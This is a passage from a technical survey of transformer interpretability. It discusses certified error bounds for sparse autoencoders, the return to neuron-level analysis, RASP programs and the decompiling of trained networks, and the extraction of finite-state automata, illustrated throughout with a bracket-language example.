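For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the certified δ was below 1, similar to the differences that paraphrasing caused in the model's own activations. δ was much larger at later layers, where the autoencoders were arguably too inaccurate to interpret meaningfully. The errors that the attack found grew along with the certified bound, so the verifier's conservative estimates cannot fully explain the increase. Transcoders generally had larger gaps, as expected, because they have to imitate a computation.

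Training can reduce the gap. Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with an added penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. The certified δ fell by about 90 percent, and the average number of active features fell from 74.4 to 13.9. But the median bound was still about 50 for boxes that extended only a median of 0.69 from their centers, and the bound was above 870 for a quarter of the test sentences. In boxes with a radius of just 0.01, the same kind of retraining raised the median bound from 11 to 30. Retraining apparently makes the autoencoder somewhat less accurate close to the original input but more stable farther away.

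The ranges that the verifier computes can also guarantee that a feature stays in the top 20. This holds if fewer than 20 other features can reach its lowest possible value anywhere in the box. Even after retraining, only 2 to 3 of the 20 features passed this test. The rest might also stay in the top 20, but the test doesn't guarantee it. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2's own fragility, since the retrained autoencoder follows the model more closely. But the median bound is 50, so the autoencoder could still contribute.

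Even if δ is small, the list of features may be incomplete, because a replacement network may have no feature for something unsafe. The choice of features is also somewhat arbitrary. Ladner and Althoff cite work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features.

### The return to neurons

Researchers accepted these difficulties because they thought neurons could not be interpreted. In 2026 several groups challenged that assumption. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits built from MLP neurons can be about as small and as faithful as those built from autoencoder features. They used the neurons' activations as the parts, rather than the coordinates of the layer's output.

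The earlier pessimism may stem partly from researchers labeling neurons by the texts that made them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fires in a question about a password-cracking tool and in another about the fourth Gospel. These contexts look unrelated, but in both the neuron promotes the word "John", which is part of the tool's name, John the Ripper, and the name of the Gospel's traditional author.

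Shone and Dunlap read such contributions with the Jacobian lens, which relies on averaged rates of change. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe it as a way to find the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

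The 1 percent figure is about what a neuron adds at one moment. In many newer models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron either adds its vector or subtracts it. A neuron with a different function for each sign would still pass.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also counts the two signs separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. He warns that the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

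Cammarata's argument against superposition rests more on image models. InceptionV1, an early image model, was a standard example of a network with uninterpretable neurons, especially in its last layer. He retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, whereas superposition would predict mixtures of unrelated concepts. He thinks most of the apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's role spreads during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

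The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied a newer language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had one role or one dominant role, though some were polysemantic. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95 percent accuracy, though random text is a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, the model simulated the neuron's activations token by token, which recovered 73 percent of the restorable damage from removing the neuron.

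The sparsity result does not carry over fully to other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody could read that many neurons for a single prediction, even if each had a clear label. The result of Arora and colleagues is compatible with these counts because a circuit for one narrow behavior can be smaller. The same post reports that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorts tokens, though the test did not include the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

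Another objection concerns the texts used for testing. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation should predict behavior in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Leaving these out is a serious gap for safety, because a model is least likely to do something unexpected on ordinary text. Still, neurons have proved useful in practice. For example, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped auditors find hidden behaviors.

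### What a proof about a replacement covers

Suppose someone replaces the bracket network's MLP with a transcoder and wants to prove that the network never allows a fifth opening bracket. The score for *a* is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final stream, with weights u_j. If the transcoder is δ-equivalent to the MLP, and we ignore layer normalization, replacing one with the other changes the score by at most

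δ × (|u_1| + |u_2| + …).

The proof must therefore show that when four brackets are open, the modified network's score is below zero by at least δ times the sum of the absolute weights, not just that it is never positive. If the absolute weights add up to 10 and δ is 0.05, the score must be −0.5 or lower.

The bound on δ also has to hold for every relevant string. Ladner and Althoff's certificates cover boxes around particular sentences, one layer at a time. They can be joined into a certificate for a whole model only if each layer's possible outputs fit inside the next layer's box. The boxes are still too small for that, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2.

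A circuit that keeps every neuron has no replacement error, because the sum at the start of this section is exact. Dropping neurons to make the circuit readable introduces error. The 2.9 percent rise in loss is an average over text and does not limit how much any single prediction can change. In the bracket network, the activations that carry the tiny difference between three and four open brackets on a long string may be weak enough for this pruning to remove.

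## Programs: RASP and the recovery of code from trained transformers

A circuit lists the parts of a network that matter and the connections between them, but a reader still has to work out what those parts compute. A program specifies the computation, and anyone can run it and compare its outputs with the network's. Most programming languages are a poor fit for transformers because they depend on loops, while a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, therefore designed RASP around the steps a transformer can carry out.

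### Running a RASP program by hand

A RASP program works on sequences that are as long as its input. It starts with `tokens`, which holds the symbols, and `indices`, which holds their positions, counted from 0. An *elementwise operation* computes a new value at each position from existing values at that position, as an MLP does. *Select* compares positions in pairs and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as having the same symbol. *Aggregate* then averages a sequence over the marked positions. Select and aggregate together act like an attention head that attends equally to every position it selects.

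The following lines, adapted from a bracket-checking program by Weiss and colleagues, compare the shares of a and b up to each position:

```
before  = select(indices, indices, <=)
share_a = aggregate(before, 1 if tokens == "a" else 0)
share_b = aggregate(before, 1 if tokens == "b" else 0)
balance = share_a - share_b
```

On the string aab, the first line marks position 0 for the first symbol, positions 0 and 1 for the second, and all three for the third. The averages are then:

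| | a | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| share_a | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| share_b | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| balance | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

A positive balance means that at least one bracket is open, so b may come next. But the balance is 1 after both a and aa, so it does not determine how many brackets are open. Putting the bracket network's start marker in front of the string solves this problem. For aab, the balance at the three symbols is then 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, and the marker's share is 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Dividing each balance by the marker's share gives 1, 2 and 1, the depth at each symbol.

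A RASP program also shows how many layers and heads a transformer needs to run it. Weiss and colleagues' program for strings in which two kinds of brackets must balance independently needs two layers and three heads. They also trained transformers on several tasks and compared the attention patterns with those of their programs. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the similarity varied and that the patterns for reversing a string matched only partially. Training may therefore produce a different method from the one a programmer would write.

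Later dialects differ mainly in which values and averages they allow. RASP-L, from Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, is meant to contain only programs that a transformer can easily learn. Its numbers are small integers, and it can compare positions or move by one but cannot, for example, halve a position, because a network that learned to do this on short inputs would probably fail on longer ones. C-RASP, defined in *Counting Like Transformers* (2024), works with true-or-false values and counts. It can count the positions so far that meet a condition, add counts and compare them. In C-RASP, the bracket rule forbids another a when

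count(b) + 4 × count(marker) ≤ count(a).

D-RASP, the dialect of Huang and colleagues, is the closest to a real transformer. Its variables are vectors of real numbers, and its attention weights come from a softmax, so they can be unequal. Huang and colleagues proved that D-RASP without positions defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP if it rounds its results to a fixed number of bits and uses only parameters that give rational attention weights.

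### Two earlier routes to a readable network

Before anyone could recover programs from ordinary networks, researchers built networks whose programs they already knew. Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that converts RASP code into transformer weights. It represents the program as a graph and lists the values each variable can take. It then turns each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, assigns these parts to layers, and writes out the matrices. Every variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream. For example, a program that computes the fraction of symbols so far that are x uses 14 dimensions, of which 12 encode the input, one records whether the current symbol is x, and one holds the fraction.

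Compiled networks are useful for testing interpretability methods because the right answer is known in advance. Miller and colleagues compared patching methods on one such network, a tiny transformer. But Tracr can't recover a program from a network, and the networks it produces are much tidier than trained ones, since they have no layer normalization and their variables never overlap.

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) kept the network's structure simple but let training find the program. In their basic design, each head reads a few named variables, attends to exactly one position and writes its result to a separate slot, and each MLP is a lookup table. Gradient-based training cannot choose directly between discrete options, so it starts with soft mixtures of them and gradually sharpens these into single choices. A fixed procedure then converts the trained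 network into Python code that behaves identically. *Weights to Code* (2026) uses the same idea in a design called the Discrete Transformer.

The sharpening can destroy what the network has learned. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) found that an addition network got 90.5 percent of complete answers right in its soft form, while the program extracted at the same point in training got 14.2 percent right. Scores for single tokens can also mislead. On a task that ranks symbols by how often they occur, one program got 82.9 percent of tokens right but only 16.5 percent of complete answers.

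Another program had to label each symbol with its number of occurrences. It answered every sampled test correctly but failed on seven copies of the symbol 4. Its code showed that it counted seven correctly but returned six, because no training example had required the answer seven and so seven was missing from its list of possible labels. Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts and retrained five networks. All five were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of one to seven symbols from a six-symbol alphabet.

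The ranking program was harder to understand. Lee and colleagues traced one mistake in which the program counted correctly, but its learned weights combined the count with many other terms and gave the wrong symbol the highest score. They could explain individual errors like this one without recovering the full ranking method. Even when code can be run line by line, most of its decisions may still depend on a table of numbers.

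### The length-generalization conjecture

The first evidence that ordinary transformers might learn RASP-like programs was indirect. A network that has learned a method, as opposed to a collection of shortcuts, should also work on inputs longer than any it saw in training. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize in this way under three conditions:

- One transformer can solve the task at every length.
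- The solution is simple, in that someone can write it in RASP-L.
- The training data are diverse enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training inputs.

They tested the conjecture on seven tasks. Counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying strings without repeated symbols all have short RASP-L programs, and transformers generalized well on them. Transformers trained to count on lengths up to 60 were nearly perfect at length 150. Addition, parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is even or odd) and copying strings with repeated symbols have no simple RASP-L program. For addition and parity, transformers did no better than chance on inputs only five tokens longer than the training inputs.

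Zhou and colleagues also tested whether changing the tasks would change generalization. When a network could write down the running parity as it went, each step had a short program, and most networks trained on lengths above 35 reached perfect accuracy at length 50. On the most-frequent-symbol task, writing intermediate steps made the program more complicated, and generalization got worse. These experiments support the conjecture better than a list of easy and hard tasks would, because the same problem became easier or harder as predicted.

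The conjecture concerns behavior, and Zhou and colleagues did not claim that the trained weights resemble a compiled program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) later proved a version of it for C-RASP extended with some functions of position. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that experiments fitted the theory, with transformers generalizing only on the tasks that have such programs. The guarantee assumes idealized learning, however. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), it describes what a sequence of transformers converges to as the training inputs get longer.

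It does not give a sufficient training length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proved that for C-RASP in general, the necessary training length grows faster than any computable function of the program's size, so nobody can calculate, from the size alone, a length at which agreement on all shorter strings guarantees agreement on longer ones. An exponential bound exists for a fragment that *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) defines as allowing only positive coefficients. This fragment matches transformers that compute with a fixed number of bits. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) also concludes that full C-RASP is too broad for numerical bounds.

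### Decompiling a trained network

Huang and colleagues looked for the programs directly in transformers trained in the usual way. Their method rewrites the whole network as a D-RASP program and then simplifies it.

Layer normalization is the main obstacle to an exact rewriting because it divides each stream vector by its own standard deviation, which varies from vector to vector. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace this divisor with negligible effect on the network's behavior. They proved that if the replacement is exact, some D-RASP program gives the same outputs as the network on every input, and they showed how to build that program from the weights.

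The construction breaks the stream into a sum. Before the first layer, the stream is

E × token + P × pos,

where *token* and *pos* are lists of zeros with a single 1 for the current symbol and the current position, and E and P hold the network's vectors for symbols and positions. An attention score multiplies the stream at one position by the stream at another, so it splits into four terms: symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol, and position with position. In the first of these, the weights combine into a single table,

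Eᵀ Qᵀ K E,

where Q and K are the head's matrices for the position that attends and the position it attends to. The table has one row and one column for each symbol, however wide the stream is, so a person can read from it how strongly an a attends to a b.

Each head makes a new variable out of every existing one, so the program grows exponentially with the number of layers. With four heads per layer, and with each MLP split into a separate function for each input, every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 at the start to 20,000 after four layers. The selection lines pair these variables with one another, so the program for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent symbol has 16,201,616 lines.

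The simplification starts with *causal pruning*, which attaches an adjustable gate to each connection and trains the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original network's. A learned constant, the same at every position, replaces whatever a closed gate blocks. Training also sets the constants that replace the layer-normalization divisors. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method prunes connections between whole components first, then the separate paths through them, and finally the individual terms of the attention scores.

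It then tries to replace what is left with operations from a library of *primitives*, such as "attend to the same symbol", "attend to the previous position" and "keep only the largest entry". A replacement stays if the program still matches the network well enough. Primitives replaced 34 percent of the selection operations in the published programs, 30 percent of the projections onto output scores and 19 percent of the MLP operations. For the rest, the method simplifies the tables of numbers where it can, and a person has to interpret the tables and the remaining MLPs.

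### Which networks turned out to contain programs

Huang and colleagues trained networks for every task on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150, as they had with the bracket network. For each task they kept the network that generalized best, and for some tasks they also kept others for comparison. A program had to meet the 90 percent standard on random inputs of up to 150 symbols to count as successful.

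At least one network generalized to longer inputs on eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, which included sorting, copying and addition. In the main comparison, the method decompiled every network that generalized and none of the others. Networks also generalized on 14 of the 17 formal languages, which included D4, and the method recovered programs for nine of those 14. It recovered none for the remaining three languages.

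The program for the four-layer network shrank from more than 16 million lines to three, which average the symbols, turn the averages into scores, and apply the softmax. The program for a one-layer network on the same task started at 56 lines and ended up identical. Some of the other successes are less impressive because the tasks are easy. For strings of only 1s, the program is a constant, and for repetitions of "10" it looks up the next symbol from the current one.

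Generalization and decompilation were less closely linked when Huang and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points on each of the eight tasks. On the task of copying strings in which no pair of neighboring symbols repeats, all ten generalized but only seven could be decompiled. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, none generalized well, yet two could be decompiled. The programs were fairly stable. The ten networks for the most-frequent-symbol task had seven different pruned graphs, but all decompiled to the same program, because a program doesn't specify which head or layer carries out a step.

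### The bracket program, line by line

The D4 network has one layer with two heads, and pruning leaves only one of the heads. In simplified notation, the full program is:

```
1. shares   = average of token over all positions so far
2. verdicts = mlp(shares)
3. scores   = verdicts
4. allowed  = sigmoid(scores)
```

After a start marker and aab, line 1 gives 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for a and 1/4 for b. Line 2 applies the threshold rules to these shares. The score for a is positive because 2/4 − 1/4 is less than four times 1/4, and the score for b is positive because a has the larger share. The score for the end of the string is negative because the shares of a and b differ. The program therefore allows a or b next, but not the end of the string.

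Networks for other depths learned variations on this method. In the networks for depths two and twelve, attention weighted a and b unequally, and later steps compensated for the difference. The program for depth twelve has 14 lines.

Line 2 of the code still contains an MLP because no primitive fitted that line, so Huang and colleagues inferred the threshold rule from the MLP's outputs on sample inputs rather than reading it from the code. The samples fit the rule well, but they cannot establish that the MLP follows it for every mixture of shares that a string can produce.

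The rule is slightly more accurate than the network. It gives the right answer on every beginning of a D4 string. The network made no errors in tests at lengths up to 100, but between 101 and 150 it got every step right on only 98.3 percent of strings. On the other 1.7 percent, it departs from the rule at least once, and any of those departures could be a fifth opening bracket. Proving the safety property for the rule therefore does not prove it for the network.

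### One program for many lengths

Huang and colleagues use the task of copying a sequence with no repeated symbols to show what a program adds to a circuit. If the input is 14 23 6 9, followed by a separator, and the network has so far copied 14 and 23, the next symbol should be 6. The program first records, at every position, the symbol before it. It then finds the earlier position where the recorded symbol matches the current one, 23, and outputs the symbol at that position, 6. This is how an induction head works, and the pipeline recovered the method without anyone suggesting it.

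Like the bracket circuit, a position-by-position circuit for copying would need edges from every position where the matching symbol might be, and a new graph for each length. In the program, a single selection line covers every position at every length and also specifies what the head attends to.

"Every length" here means every length up to a fixed maximum, because the network has learned vectors for only that many positions. The copying program uses positions, so it can't describe this network on longer strings. The D4 program doesn't use positions and makes sense for strings of any length, but the evidence that it describes the network covers only strings of up to 150 symbols.

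### What success and failure leave open

A failure to decompile a network is weak evidence that it contains no short program. When the method fails on a network that does not generalize, Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the network, which probably relies on shortcuts. They also acknowledge that the method can miss a program when a constant cannot replace the layer-normalization divisor. This seems to have happened with the network trained on brackets nested up to three deep. The method found no program for it, even though the network was perfect at every tested length and the task has an obvious counting rule. The method did find programs for depths two, four and twelve.

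The method may also have failed because it had to reproduce messy behavior on long inputs, where the networks were often wrong. Huang and colleagues tested this with six networks that were nearly perfect on inputs up to length 50 and poor beyond it. When the program had to match the network only up to length 50, three of the six could be decompiled. The failure of the other three suggests that some networks use a complicated method even where they get the right answers, though this test also relied on constant divisors.

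Even a perfect score on random strings doesn't rule out failure on an unusual one, as the seven copies of 4 showed, and a 90 percent match is a weaker standard still. The D4 network was trained only on valid strings, so its score doesn't apply to invalid ones.

Even perfect agreement would not show which method the network uses. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiled two programs that detect an `a` followed directly by a `b` into networks. One program applies a single rule to the pair, and the other checks separately whether the previous symbol is `a` and the current one is `b`. The two networks gave identical answers at all 98 positions of the 30 possible strings of one to four symbols.

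Huang and colleagues have better evidence than matching outputs, because their programs keep much of the network's own attention and output weights. However, the pruning procedure trains constants to make the outputs agree, and it fits new MLPs when it splits an original one. These additions could hide a difference between how the program and the network compute their outputs. The results make it likely that small transformers often learn simple programs for simple tasks, but they do not show that any particular program is exactly what a network computes.

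### Programs for parts of language models

No one has decompiled a whole language model in this way, and Huang and colleagues think a short program is unlikely to describe one, because its training data are so varied. The size of the starting program would also be a problem, since by their formula a network with 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small, would have about 2 × 10^17 variables before pruning. They think it more plausible that language models contain small programs for particular tasks, as the presence of induction heads suggests.

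Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, looked for programs one attention head at a time. They showed a language model a summary of where a head attends on sample texts and asked it to write Python code that predicts the pattern from the text alone. After one round of corrections, they compared the code with the head on new texts. Their score divides the overlap between the real and predicted attention weights by their combined extent:

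score = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â),

where A is a real weight and Â is the predicted one. If a head divides its attention equally between two words and the program puts everything on one of them, the score is 0.5/1.5, or one third.

With the best available program for each head, the average score was 69 percent for GPT-2 small, 74 percent for TinyLlama and 79 percent for a Llama model with about three billion parameters. For 95.8 percent of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 percent in TinyLlama, the best program was one written for a different head, which suggests that many heads have similar patterns. A large share of GPT-2's heads attend mainly to the first token, a pattern that a very short program can predict.

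Hayes and colleagues then replaced the models' real attention patterns with the programs, starting with the heads that had the highest scores. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16 percent on average. Programs from the wrong category raised it by over 1,000 percent within the first 5 to 10 percent of heads.

A comparison with deleting the heads is less favorable. In TinyLlama, deleting heads was no worse than replacing them with programs until about a quarter of the heads were affected. In GPT-2, deletion and replacement gave nearly the same results on multiple-choice tests until about half the heads were affected. The heads that programs describe best often contribute little to the model's performance. The programs also predict only where a head attends. The original weights still determine what information it moves, and all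 the MLPs remain in place.

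## Finite-state machines: describing a network by its states and transitions

The bracket program averages over the whole string again at every position, whereas a finite-state machine needs only its current state and the next symbol. Formally, a *deterministic automaton* has a finite set of states Q, an alphabet Σ, a start state q₀, a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a set F of accepting states. It accepts a string if reading the string from q₀ leads to a state in F.

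A *Moore machine* has an output function γ in place of F, which gives every state a label. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, point out that several common ways of training networks on formal languages amount to imitating a Moore machine. Next-symbol prediction is one of them, with the set of allowed symbols as the label. For D4 the machine is:

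| State | After a | After b | Label (allowed next) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 (start) | Depth 1 | Dead | a, end |
| Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 0 | a, b |
| Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 1 | a, b |
| Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 2 | a, b |
| Depth 4 | Dead | Depth 3 | b |
| Dead | Dead | Dead | nothing |

The dead state is for strings that no continuation can make valid. A plain automaton for D4 has the same transitions, and its only accepting state is depth 0.

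### When two histories count as the same state

A language determines how many states an automaton needs to recognize it. Two strings u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation w, either both uw and vw belong to the language or neither does. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, as stated in *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025), a finite automaton can recognize a language exactly when this relation divides all strings into finitely many classes. The smallest such automaton has one state for each class.

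In D4, ab and aabb are equivalent because any string that completes one also completes the other. The strings a and aa are not equivalent, because adding b completes only a. No string completes b, ba or aaaaa, so all three belong to the dead class, which is one of six classes in total.

The criterion covers whole continuations because the next symbol alone is not enough to distinguish states. Depths 1, 2 and 3, for example, have the same label in the table. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example, a version of Connect Four with seven columns of 1,000 places each, where the game ends only when the board is full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of states.

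### Learning a machine by asking questions

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, finds the smallest automaton for an unknown language using two kinds of queries. A *membership query* returns whether one string belongs to the language or, for a Moore machine, the string's label. An *equivalence query* checks a complete proposed machine and returns a counterexample if the machine is wrong.

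The algorithm keeps a table whose rows are strings and whose columns are continuations. Each entry is the label of the row's string followed by the column's. Rows with identical entries count provisionally as the same state. The table has to be *closed*, meaning that adding a symbol to any row's string gives entries that some row already has. It also has to be *consistent*, meaning that strings with identical entries still have identical entries after the same symbol. On D4 the algorithm can run as follows:

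1. The table starts with the empty string as its only row and only column. Adding a or b gives new labels, so both become rows. The table is now closed and describes three states: depth 0, "something is open", and dead.
2. This machine treats a and aa alike, so it wrongly allows aab to end. With aab and its beginnings as rows, the table is inconsistent, because a and aa have the same label but ab and aab do not. The algorithm adds b as a column, which separates depth 1 from depths 2 and 3.
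3. The new machine has four states and wrongly allows another a after aaaa. This counterexample leads the algorithm to add a as a column.
4. The table now has six different kinds of row, and the third equivalence query finds no error.

| Row | Nothing added | b added | a added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | a, end | nothing | a, b |
| a | a, b | a, end | a, b |
| aa | a, b | a, b | a, b |
| aaa | a, b | a, b | b |
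| aaaa | b | a, b | nothing |
| b | nothing | nothing | nothing |

If the unknown language is the set of strings a neural network accepts, running the network once answers a membership query. An equivalence query is harder to answer because nobody can compare the network with the proposed machine on every string.

### Extraction from recurrent networks

Researchers first tried this on recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and update a hidden vector after each one: h_i = f(h_(i−1), x_i). The hidden vector acts as a state, but its values are continuous. In 2018 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav divided the space of hidden vectors into regions and treated each region as a state of an approximate machine. They answered equivalence queries by comparing this machine with the one L* proposed. When the two disagreed, either the proposed machine was wrong about the network, which gave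 a counterexample, or a region mixed two states and had to be split. Other methods learn from recorded runs instead of queries. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) presents one that handles very large or even infinite alphabets.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method for turning a network's finite-state machine into Python code. MIPS searches for the smallest recurrent network that solves a task perfectly, simplifies its weights, and groups its hidden vectors into clusters. The clusters often form a grid, so MIPS can label each one with a few integers or bits. The functions for the next state and the output then become lookup tables, and MIPS searches for short formulas that fit them. In a network that added binary numbers, the four clusters represented the four possible combinations of the output digit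 and the carry, which are one bit each.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples, solved 30. The comparison is dated, but MIPS's failures are still instructive. The benchmark contained only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, so in the 30 tasks MIPS failed, a working network existed but the extraction failed. Sometimes noise put a few wrong integers in the lookup table. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent digit, the network stored information in continuous quantities and had no small set of states to find. The shares of a and b in the bracket network are also continuous quantities. Neither MIPS nor GPT-4 solved the task of checking whether brackets balance.

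### Extraction from transformers

Because a transformer has no single hidden vector that it updates with each symbol, Adriaensen and Maene used the vector just before the output scores and otherwise followed the 2018 method. They argue that a transformer that recognizes a regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognize) must in effect compute the correct state, even if it does so from the whole string at once.

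In one experiment, researchers trained one-layer transformers on valid and invalid strings of 32 symbols to name the state of the target machine. They recovered the target machine exactly in all three runs for five of the seven languages, including the language of brackets nested at most one deep and the language of brackets nested at most two deep.

Their parity results, however, show that extraction can return a machine that does not match the network. The parity networks made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and they were right less than half the time near the end of 100-symbol strings. Two of the three extractions still returned the correct parity machine. Across the three runs, the extracted machines matched the networks' predictions late in the strings only about half the time. The search for counterexamples presumably stopped before it reached strings long enough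 to expose the difference.

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, first approximated the transformer with a step-by-step model that has continuous states, and then extracted an automaton from that model. They acknowledge that the transitions are simulated, because the transformer processes all symbols at once. Adriaensen and Maene object that the automaton reflects the intermediate model's states rather than the transformer's.

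### Do language models keep a consistent state?

The Myhill–Nerode criterion also lets us test a network without extracting a machine. Vafa and colleagues proposed two such tests. The *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes histories that lead to different states and checks whether the network accepts the right continuations after each. For brackets, the first test could use ab and aabb, and the second could use a and aa, because bb is a legal continuation only of aa.

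Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan. The networks' preferred next turn was legal nearly 100 percent of the time. Yet a model trained on random routes, despite near-perfect distinction, scored only 0.50 out of 1 for compression, and one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. They concluded that the taxi models were very far from recovering the street map. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle that specified the full arrangement, but scored 0.21 for compression on such puzzles.

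Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-route model and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90 percent accuracy. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected from the compression test, including the 94 that failed it, the model internally represented the correct shared intersection after both routes.

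The failures came later in the ride, on long and unusual routes, where the signal for the current position weakened and the signal for another intersection could overpower it. The model then proposed a turn that was legal at that other intersection. Moving the destination farther away lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17, although the shared intersection was as readable as before. Strengthening the correct position signal raised the overall score from 0.52 to 0.69.

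This is good evidence that the model contains a map, but the map doesn't always describe the model's behavior correctly. In one test, 8.5 percent of rides included an illegal move, which a machine built from the street map would never make. The map is useful for explaining how the model navigates, but not for ruling out illegal turns by the model. Training makes some difference. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 for a transformer that also learned to predict its own next internal state.

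Large language models also have trouble tracking some kinds of state. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts problems into four levels by how variables change. At the easiest level, a variable keeps its first value. At the second, a new value can replace it; at the third, the new value can be calculated from the old one (as in x = x + 5); and at the fourth, two variables can swap values. The transitions of D4 belong to the second level. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two GPT-6 models did well on the first two levels but fell to chance on the other two once the input reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

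### The string ba

The counting program and the automaton give the same answers on every prefix of a D4 string, but not on other strings. The comparison below is a worked example calculated from the recovered rule, not a published experiment.

After the start marker and ba, the marker, a and b each have a share of 1/3. The shares of a and b are equal, so the program allows the string to end, as if the brackets balanced. It also allows another a, because the difference between those two shares, zero, is less than four times the marker's share. The automaton entered its dead state at the b, so it allows nothing.

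| String | a's minus b's | Program allows | Automaton allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0 | a, end | a, end |
| b | −1 | a | nothing |
| ba | 0 | a, end | nothing |
| aaaaa | 5 | b | nothing |
| aaaaab | 4 | b | nothing |

On arbitrary strings, the program is a counter with no upper or lower limit. After b, one a must follow before the program allows the string to end; after bb, two must follow, and so on. These infinitely many strings all fall in different equivalence classes, so by the Myhill–Nerode theorem no finite automaton can match the program on every string. Five states are enough if the input is restricted to valid prefixes.

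Huang and colleagues trained the actual network only on valid strings, so on ba it might follow either description or neither. Results from similar networks suggest that it has no dead state. Adriaensen and Maene also trained transformers only on valid strings. For three languages, including brackets one level deep, the small machines they extracted were the target machines without the dead state, which no training string had reached.

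da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, found the same kind of discrepancy in a transformer trained to recognize balanced brackets of any depth. This language has infinitely many states, so they extracted a grammar instead of a finite automaton. The original extraction method runs the network only on strings whose brackets match and assumes that it rejects all others. The resulting grammar was exactly right for balanced brackets. But when da Silva and Yovine also ran the network on badly matched strings, it accepted them in 9,535 of 12,001 queries. This is not an error rate, because the learning algorithm chose the queries and several can stand for the same string. Still, one accepted string is enough to show that the grammar does not describe the network on all inputs.

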